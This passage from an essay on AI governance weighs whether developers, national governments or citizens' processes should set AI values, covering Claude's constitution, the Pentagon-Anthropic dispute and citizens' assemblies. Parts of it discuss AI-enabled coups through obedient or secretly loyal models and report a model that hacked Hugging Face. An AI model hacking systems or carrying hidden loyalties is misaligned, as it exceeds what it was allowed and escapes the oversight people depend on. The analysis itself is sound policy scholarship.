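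This objection is serious if attack is easier than defence. The printing press is a poor guide to a technology that one person might use to kill millions, because the good that other users do cannot undo that harm. Naam partly accepts this, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that a model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers how everyone could actually get an AI. The developer who first builds a superintelligence might simply keep it. Dickens therefore describes a gradual plan:

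1. Give everyone a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve AI a little, so that the new generation could not defeat all the earlier AIs combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new version to itself would risk an unwinnable conflict with the rest of the world. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the developer's power to refuse, and doubts the plan would help if attack is easier than defence.

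The safe size of each improvement also depends on who owns the computing power, because giving everyone the same model does not give them equal power. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI force's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its model. A developer with 20% of the world's computing power would need a model four times as good as everyone else's to match their combined strength. A developer with 40% would need one only 1.5 times as good.

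Someone would also have to keep progress slow. Dickens thinks this would take an international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down data centres if one party broke the rules. Dickens prefers a pause in AI development, since it would need much the same measures.

Even if the plan worked, it would protect only those who received an AI. Dickens notes that factory-farmed chickens won't get one, and that digital minds might not either. Billions of AIs with conflicting goals could also fight wars, or threaten to torture some beings to influence others. An AI that faithfully follows its owner's wishes might carry out such a threat if the owner insisted.

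## Letting AI developers decide

The company that trains a personal AI settles many value questions before the owner starts using it, including what the AI will refuse and whose instructions it will follow. Two leading developers publish the rules they train their models towards. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Model Spec.

### The rules each company writes

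*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, so its content directly affects how Claude acts. A much shorter version from 2023 took principles from sources as different as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, the new version explains the reasons for its rules and ranks whose instructions take priority, with Anthropic first, then businesses that build products on Claude, then users of those products.

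OpenAI's ranking is similar. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels in the December 2025 Model Spec as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI writes the rules at the top two levels, and "developer" here means a business customer. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because that rule is a hard limit, but should generally insult a user who asks for a roast, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

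OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their rules without anyone else's consent. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that an earlier version put every rule inside the ranking, so whoever held the top position could change the rest. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* invites anyone to copy and adapt the text, but editing a copy does not change ChatGPT. Rules that are easy to change have advantages. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to change, because it is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. Yudkowsky wanted his starting procedure to be revisable for similar reasons, but he wanted humanity to revise it.

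Anthropic forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude must judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately. Anthropic tells it to consider whether the method is fair, whether courts, voters or a free press can still check the power, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI relies more on fixed prohibitions. It commits to human control over how AI behaves and forbids uses of its models that erode participation in civic life.

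By Anthropic's own standards, its power over Claude's values is only partly legitimate. It won its position largely by selling a good product, and it publishes Claude's constitution. But voters can't remove the people who write the constitution, and courts can step in only if the company breaks the law. Writers for Lawfare object that the word "constitution" gives a corporate product the authority of public law. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the text as an alignment tool that creates no legal liability, so a user probably couldn't sue Anthropic merely because Claude had violated it.

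### Reasons to let developers decide

Someone has to set an AI's default behavior. If a business and one of its users gave Claude conflicting instructions, and Claude's developer had written no rule for such conflicts, accidents of training would determine what Claude did.

Developers also know their systems best and can act quickly. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns. An outside regulator might have taken much longer to notice the problem. However, technical knowledge mainly helps a company predict what a rule will do, and is much less useful for deciding whether the rule is fair.

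Another argument is that the law is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Duball reports some evidence for this in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Speaker of the House of Representatives said that technological change had already made the proposals of a House task force on AI obsolete.

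Lawmaking is slow, which is a good reason for developers to set rules in the meantime, but not to keep control once a legislature is ready to act. Part of the delay is political. Duball notes that President Trump opposed federal legislation, and a company that benefits from such opposition can hardly cite the delay as proof that it must decide.

Customers who dislike a company's rules can also go elsewhere. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, similarly says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. But the customer is often a business. Tenants rejected by a landlord's AI, for example, never chose the model. Both companies also rank the business above the user. Competition may also make the rules worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns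 that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. And switching suppliers cannot settle questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether anyone may create billions of artificial minds.

### Reasons to doubt their right

In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others must be able to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are the ones who hold it. Without that justification, power threatens people's freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves together. By this standard, as by Pettit's, a developer would not gain the right to write the rules just because its rules were fair.

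Customers who buy an AI product can't authorise its developer to set terms for people who never signed up. Someone who pays for ChatGPT agrees to OpenAI's terms only for themselves.

Developers also have a financial interest in many of the questions they settle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. This interest matters even if Amodei was sincere, because a sincere person can still underrate reasons that would cost their company money. OpenAI has listed keeping its "license to operate" among the aims of the Model Spec. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

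Developers have the same conflict of interest when they decide the status of artificial minds. In the constitution, Anthropic admits that it does not know whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, but the company still decides what to do about the uncertainty.

People who object to a developer's rule have nowhere independent to appeal. Courts offer some protection, and Duball reports a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. But a court would ask whether OpenAI broke the law, and no law covers most value questions about AI. A company could set up its own appeals body, but that would have the same limits as Meta's Oversight Board.

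In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw worries that Anthropic's constitution works well enough to make people complacent about who should be writing it.

### What the companies say about democratic control

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. In 2023 its leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and defaults of AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman now want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would restrain the labs but would not by itself give the public a say.

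*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) collects several of Amodei's statements about governments. In a February 2026 interview, he suggested that "systems of representative government having input" could help shape Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he thought would take years to build.

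Amodei's latest proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), are more concrete. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the pace of progress and the use of AI to build better AI. He also describes steps Anthropic has already taken voluntarily. If Congress passed a strong version of this law, outsiders would have real power over Anthropic. But all five of the law's principles concern safety and speed, so Anthropic would still choose Claude's values.

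Lovely argues that these offers leave out the main question, which is whether to build a machine that could replace human workers. Companies only ask people how they would adjust AI, as Anthropic did when it consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, and the companies decide whether to use the answers. Lovely suggests it would be strange if an entrepreneur had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. Lovely was responding to a dispute over whether some Anthropic staff want to hand decisions to AI, but the objection applies even if humans stay in charge.

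Amodei defends building AI by arguing that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not get there first. His argument depends on how much risk people should accept to avoid a rival's victory. That is a value question, and nobody has put it to the public, though a well-informed public might agree with him. Lovely's claim that the public would vote against building AI is less convincing, since the evidence offered is mostly pointed questions to Amodei. A vote in one country also would not stop the others. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes letting a citizens' assembly decide the pace. The assembly would represent humanity and be independent of both the labs and national governments.

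### Why obedient AI removes an old check on power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on people who can refuse orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and they obey a few people, those people could seize power without persuading anyone else to help. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader instead of an institution, systems given a secret loyalty in training, and small groups with sole access to the most capable models. The leaders of an AI company might be able to bring about any of these. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei included AI companies among the possible threats and admitted that it was awkward for him to say so.

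An illegal order can be much less likely to succeed if it needs many people's cooperation. As a rough illustration, suppose an order requires 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that they all obey stays close to 90%. Real commanders influence each other, so the difference is smaller in practice, but they still vary more than copies do.

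Copies could also make refusal more effective, because if Anthropic successfully trained Claude to refuse such orders, nearly every copy would refuse. Belshaw quotes a passage from the constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The passage also covers orders from Anthropic. Such a refusal would be a deliberate exception to intent alignment, since Claude would not do what its principal wanted.

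The weakness is that a company that trained its AI to refuse can also retrain it to comply. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining, with good reason, because people must be able to correct an AI whose values have gone wrong. Refusal therefore restrains a company's leaders only if somebody outside their control can check that the AI still refuses. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, publishing rules about what they will refuse, and giving more than one group access to powerful capabilities.

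A coup may be unlikely, because AI systems would have to replace most of the people whose cooperation matters, and rival companies and governments would have AI of their own. But the checks have to be in place before AI can replace those people, because afterwards there may be no one left whose refusal would stop the leaders.

### Trusts and nonprofit boards

Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures that are supposed to keep them from deciding everything based on profit. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, would eventually elect most of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

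OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to decide, but they could not run the company without employees, so the need for staff cooperation weakened the board's formal check and protected the chief executive. A company whose AI did most of the work would be less vulnerable to a walkout, so control of the AI would matter more than the staff's approval.

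When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety conditions before allowing the change. They can enforce these conditions in court, which makes them a more independent check than a board. But they can only hold OpenAI to its promises and to a charitable mission that OpenAI wrote itself.

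### The White House commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to keep strong internal controls, prevent their models from hacking other systems, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to review the results. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

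Trump called the commitment "morally binding". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the commitment is under 400 words long, that it includes no way to hold companies liable for a breach, and that Microsoft did not sign it. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that companies still cannot simply ignore a voluntary code when demands for regulation are growing. The commitment also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

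In December the companies agreed to the deadlines below, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team works for the company it monitors |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No date for finishing the audit |
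| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls | The company writes the plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards are the company's own |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The company promises only to aim for it |

Stan describes the developers' safety pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. LaCasse also reports that several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain, promising to keep humans in control of AI, but that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

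The White House commitment could make AI companies safer, and a critical audit would embarrass a company that ignored it. But none of the commitment's steps address who chooses an AI's values. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work perfectly without asking who authorised the company to decide what those controls protect.

### Judging a developer that claims to be a trustee

A developer might reply that it is only holding value questions in trust until the public can settle them. In law, a trustee manages property for someone else, must answer to that person for how they manage it, and cannot treat it as their own. A designer can test the developer's claim with the questions below.

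| Check | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Who can change the rules, and who hears about it beforehand? | The company changes them alone and announces it later |
| Outside veto | Can anyone outside the company stop a change or a release? | Outsiders can only advise |
| Disclosure | Can outsiders check that the models follow the published rules? | The company publishes the rules but not the evidence |
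| Handover date | When will someone else take over, and who? | The company will decide when the public is ready |

Anthropic and OpenAI do best on disclosure. Both publish their main rules, and Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators need to examine the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, because a secret loyalty would be most dangerous in the internal models.

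Developers do worse on the outside veto. In June 2026 Trump ordered a review that gives US security agencies early access to some models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and cannot block a launch. A veto over every change would be a mistake, since a company may need to fix a dangerous fault within hours. The company could make urgent repairs at once and let an outside body reverse them later, but it would need approval before changing the ranking of principals or the rules on seizing power.

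The developer's promise to hand over these decisions is the hardest one to make credible. A fixed date might arrive before any suitable body exists, but a condition such as "when democratic institutions are ready" lets the developer postpone the handover indefinitely. Someone else should therefore judge whether the condition has been met, and the developer should agree in advance that after a set date it needs their permission to keep deciding.

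## Letting national governments decide

A national government could be the outside body that tells a developer when to hand over its decisions. Governments already make the laws that developers work under, and some have begun to write rules about the values of AI systems.

### Why governments have a claim

A government can enforce its rules on AI developers through fines, forced shutdowns or prison sentences for managers, whereas a developer that ignores a voluntary pledge may lose only some of its reputation. Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to accept a common legal authority, because otherwise each would judge their own disputes. On this view, an existing state has a claim to authority that no company has, because it already settles disputes among the people in its territory.

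The power to enforce rules gives a ruler only de facto authority. Elected governments have a better claim to decide value questions because voters can remove them, legislatures debate in public, and courts hear complaints from people harmed by a rule. People who object to Anthropic's constitution can write to the company or stop using Claude, but those who object to a law can also sue, campaign or stand for office. Tenants rejected by a landlord's AI, for example, can vote for the people who make housing law.

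### Whom a government speaks for

This argument is much weaker outside a government's borders. The United States has most of the leading developers but only about 4% of the world's people (345 million of 8.2 billion). A law Congress wrote for those developers would affect users in nearly every country, and the rest of the world's people would have had no vote on it. By most principles of inclusion, many of them should have some say.

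Most people cannot vote out their own government either. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. Its latest estimate, according to Democracy Without Borders, is that 74% of humanity live in autocracies. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* puts the figure for 2005 at 50%. Only 7% of people now live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain rulers between elections.

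These figures depend heavily on how India is classified. Our World in Data calculates that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. India's rating as an autocracy is open to dispute, because opposition parties still win state elections there. But even if India were counted as a democracy, about 57% of people would live in autocracies, down from 74%.

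Aligned AI could also make democratic governments less dependent on their citizens. Davidson and colleagues' coup argument concerns people who refuse orders, but governments' need for revenue may matter as much. Governments need citizens to work and pay taxes, which gives citizens bargaining power. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI could pay its bills even if the whole population went on strike. Oil is a partial comparison, since many governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and face weaker demands for representation. Norway had strong elected institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. One small, rich country is thin evidence, but it suggests that parliaments and courts should have control of AI before the revenue arrives.

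### Value rules that governments have already made

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They require AI services for the public to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard turned these rules into tests. A developer must collect at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer must also collect at least 500 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer cannot comply just by making its model avoid politics.

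In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out. But someone has to decide which answers count as ideological, and the government made part of that decision when it singled out one ideology.

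The Chinese rules cover every service offered to the public, whereas the American order covers only what the government buys. Under the American order, a developer can sell other customers a different model, though training one model for everybody may be cheaper. Neither set of rules came from a legislature. Chinese agencies wrote theirs, and the American president signed the order. Because the president is elected, the order has some democratic backing, but the next president can cancel it.

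### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department have always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could kill without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute over these terms. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

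On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use another law to force Anthropic to provide Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei had already accepted that the department makes military decisions. He claimed only that Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for certain uses.

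The department has a reasonable concern, because commanders who depend on an AI need to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of a critical AI system creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. But where the law is out of date, "all lawful uses" leaves the limit largely to the executive's own lawyers. Hegseth also said he had many other suppliers, so he could have bought from one of them without punishing Anthropic.

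The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she granted a permanent injunction. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude on the department's systems, or see how the department used it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. But she said the department was free to choose another supplier.

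In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao had called the technology a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every large model is a black box, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than the others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

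For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

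The two courts decided how a government may treat a supplier that refuses to let an army use its AI for mass surveillance, but neither decided whether an army should use AI that way. Congress could set the same limit for every supplier by law, and that law would have more legitimacy than Anthropic's terms or Hegseth's demands.

### One national project or several rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would build superintelligence through a single national project, like the one that produced the atomic bomb. He prefers this to leaving superintelligence to companies because elections, courts and the military chain of command have restrained American leaders for more than two centuries, while a company's chief executive would answer to far fewer people. He also proposes bringing in allies and offering other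 countries a share of the benefits.

A national project would put the most capable AI under the same leaders as the army and the police. If AI replaced most soldiers and officials, the restraints that Aschenbrenner trusts could fail. Countries outside the project would receive benefits but have no vote, much as everyone would under Bostrom's common good principle.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would not let such a project finish. They could spy on it, then disrupt its model training with cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. Because each state could do this to the others, none could safely try to dominate the rest. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

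If deterrence worked, no government could impose its values on the whole world. But only the few states able to sabotage a distant data centre could veto such an attempt, and having a veto would not help them agree on anything. Deterrence also requires these states to see what their rivals are doing. A state might secretly improve its algorithms on computers that look ordinary, and a rival that wrongly suspected this might attack.

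### A coalition of democracies or a wider agreement

The joint oversight that Amodei suggested in September 2026 would need a coalition of democracies. Lovely doubts that Amodei would ever accept being fully subordinate to any government or group of governments. A coalition would still have a clear advantage over a national project, because several elected governments would each have to agree, so a leader who wanted to misuse the AI would need the others' help.

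Somebody would have to decide which countries qualify. If the coalition admitted every country that V-Dem rates as a democracy, it would represent 26% of humanity and exclude India. A coalition of only liberal democracies would represent 7% and exclude the United States, which V-Dem no longer rates as one, so it would have little control over the leading developers. If the founding members chose the others, they would probably admit their allies.

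British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a broader agreement. In September, he planned to use Britain's leadership of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker it, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under his proposed Manchester Compact, described in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. The public should also be confident that AI is "a force for good".

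Burnham says that elected governments must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Including them may be necessary for safety, since an uncontrollable AI would be dangerous wherever someone built it, but it means the compact cannot get its legitimacy from elections alone. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot make binding law. The compact may avoid the hardest value questions, because governments that disagree about almost everything else can still want AI to remain controllable. The compact's first guardrail, that AI "does what we want", does not specify who "we" are.

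The United Nations includes almost every state but has little power over AI. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which can only advise. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including France, which has 0.8% of the world's population.

### Counting states or counting people

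Any body in which governments vote on AI must choose between counting states and counting people. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so 97 votes make a majority if everyone takes part. By UN estimates for 2024, the 97 least populous members together have about 280 million people, which is 3.4% of humanity and less than the population of the United States. If votes were instead proportional to population, the seven most populous countries could outvote the other 186.

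The European Union counts both states and people. Most of its laws need the support of 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the same rule worldwide, a proposal would need the support of 107 states representing about 5.3 billion people.

The table shows the smallest share of humanity whose governments could pass or block a proposal under each rule. It also shows what would happen if states could count artificial minds in their populations.

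| Rule | Smallest share that can pass | Smallest share that can block | Effect of counting artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, simple majority | 3.4% | 3.4% | None |
| One state, one vote, two-thirds majority | 9% | 0.9% | None |
| Votes in proportion to population | Just over 50% | 50% | States with many minds gain votes |
| EU-style double majority | 65% | 2.4% | States with many minds could block but not pass |

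A double majority prevents a small part of humanity from imposing a decision on the rest, but the 87 least populous states, with 2.4% of the world's people, could together block any proposal.

Weighting votes by population also does not require governments to consult their people. Autocratic governments would cast the votes of 74% of humanity, more than the 65% that a double majority requires. Democracies, with 26%, could not block a proposal by population, which takes more than 35%, so they would need 87 of the 193 states to vote against it.

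### Artificial minds under each arrangement

The default rule on creating artificial minds matters because it stays in force when states fail to agree. If creating large numbers of possibly conscious minds is banned until a double majority permits it, the 87 least populous states could keep the ban in place. If it is legal until a double majority forbids it, the same 87 states could keep it legal, and one of them could host the data centres. Requiring agreement before anyone creates the minds is safer, because they would be hard to remove afterwards.

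If the voting rule counted population, states would also need to agree on who belongs to it. A small country that ran 4.5 billion artificial minds and counted them as residents would have about 35.4% of the enlarged world population, enough to block any proposal. The EU requires at least four states to block a proposal, so that a few large states can't do it, and the same rule would stop this country from blocking alone. However many minds it created, it would still need 106 other states to pass a proposal. Giving each state one vote would avoid the problem completely, but Tuvalu would have as much say as India.

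The other designs handle the question less well. A national project would let one country's leaders decide for everyone. Under deterrence, a rival that saw billions of new workers as a bid for dominance might bomb the data centres and kill the minds running in them. A coalition of democracies could ban the minds at home, but it could stop other states from creating them only if it controlled the supply of advanced chips. The Manchester Compact's four guardrails do not cover the minds' status, so each government would probably decide that for itself.

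### How capture by an executive would show

A government's claim to decide value questions depends partly on institutions that its leaders can weaken. The V-Dem report describes a rapid concentration of power in the US presidency and finds that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Elections, however, remained stable. In IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*, V-Dem's Lindberg lists other changes, including political interference in the civil service and oversight bodies and intimidation of judges. These are expert judgements, and other experts might rate the same events less severely.

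For AI, an early sign of capture would be an executive that sets value rules by decree or contract when it could ask the legislature. Another would be penalties that go far beyond their stated purpose. Hegseth's ban on contractors covered business unrelated to the military. Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support.

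The same dispute is also evidence against full capture. A company sued the government and won, and officials had obeyed the court's temporary order for more than five months before the final ruling. Administration officials also disagreed publicly about Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

Court orders may be harder to enforce once AI does the work of the officials who now carry them out. Inspectors should therefore test what a government's AI systems do when the president gives an order that a court has forbidden. If the systems obey the president, the court can restrain him only as long as he chooses to comply.

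## Letting humanity decide through a collective process

A collective process would ask people directly instead of leaving the decision to their governments. Eight billion people cannot hold one discussion, so organisers must either pick a small group to deliberate for everyone or use software to combine many short contributions. Researchers and AI companies have tried both since 2022, mostly with 500 to 6,000 people.

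### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to study a question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite thousands of households at random, then draw members from those who accept, so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, argue in small groups over several weekends, and vote. Nobody can campaign for a seat, and members don't need donors or party leaders to keep one.

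Ireland held a citizens' assembly with 99 members in 2016 and 2017 to consider, among other things, the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The members recommended changing it. Parliament then called a referendum, in which 66% of voters agreed. Global assemblies have been tried much less. In 2021 the Global Assembly's organisers recruited 100 people from randomly chosen places around the world to discuss climate change, but governments at that year's UN climate summit had no duty to respond.

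A world assembly would miss many small groups. Suppose it has 1,000 seats, each filled at random from everyone alive. A group that makes up 0.1% of humanity has about 8 million members. Each seat has a 99.9% chance of going to somebody else, so the chance that the group gets no seat is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance that it gets exactly one. The assembly would need about 3,000 seats to cut the chance of missing the group to 5%.

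The same 1,000 people would still be a good guide to majority opinion, because a random sample of that size usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure. But a group with no members in the assembly can't tell the others how a rule would affect it. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but someone must first decide which groups count, which raises the boundary problem again. Quotas also do little about people who refuse the invitation, since an assembly could have the right number of young women and still include only those who enjoy political debate.

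Assemblies are also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that they take a lot of their members' time, while polls are quicker but allow no discussion.

### Mapping opinions online

Polis, an open-source platform, falls between a poll and an assembly. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) found in pilot experiments that a language model could help run these conversations, especially by summarising them.

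In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they thought irrelevant, leaving 275.

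To choose among these, they scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agreed with it. Polis had found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, more than three-quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

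Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that this is a kind of majority rule, because the principles would govern the model even for users who rejected them. The cut-off partly addresses this objection, since the larger group could not impose a statement on the smaller. But it did so by excluding statements that sharply divided the groups, such as whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

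The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. They did not ask participants what the model should do when principles conflict, which left those trade-offs to the model.

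This was a test model, and Claude kept the constitution Anthropic had written. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the trial, on respecting disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the January 2026 constitution does not mention the trial or use any of its lessons.

### Asking for fairness and for reasons

A vote records what people want, including what they want for selfish reasons. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Rawls's veil of ignorance as a remedy in 2023. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, some of whom started with advantages. Participants who did not know their own position in the group were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off. They were also more likely to keep their choice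 after learning their position. However, the stakes were small, and the researchers had selected the principles participants could choose from.

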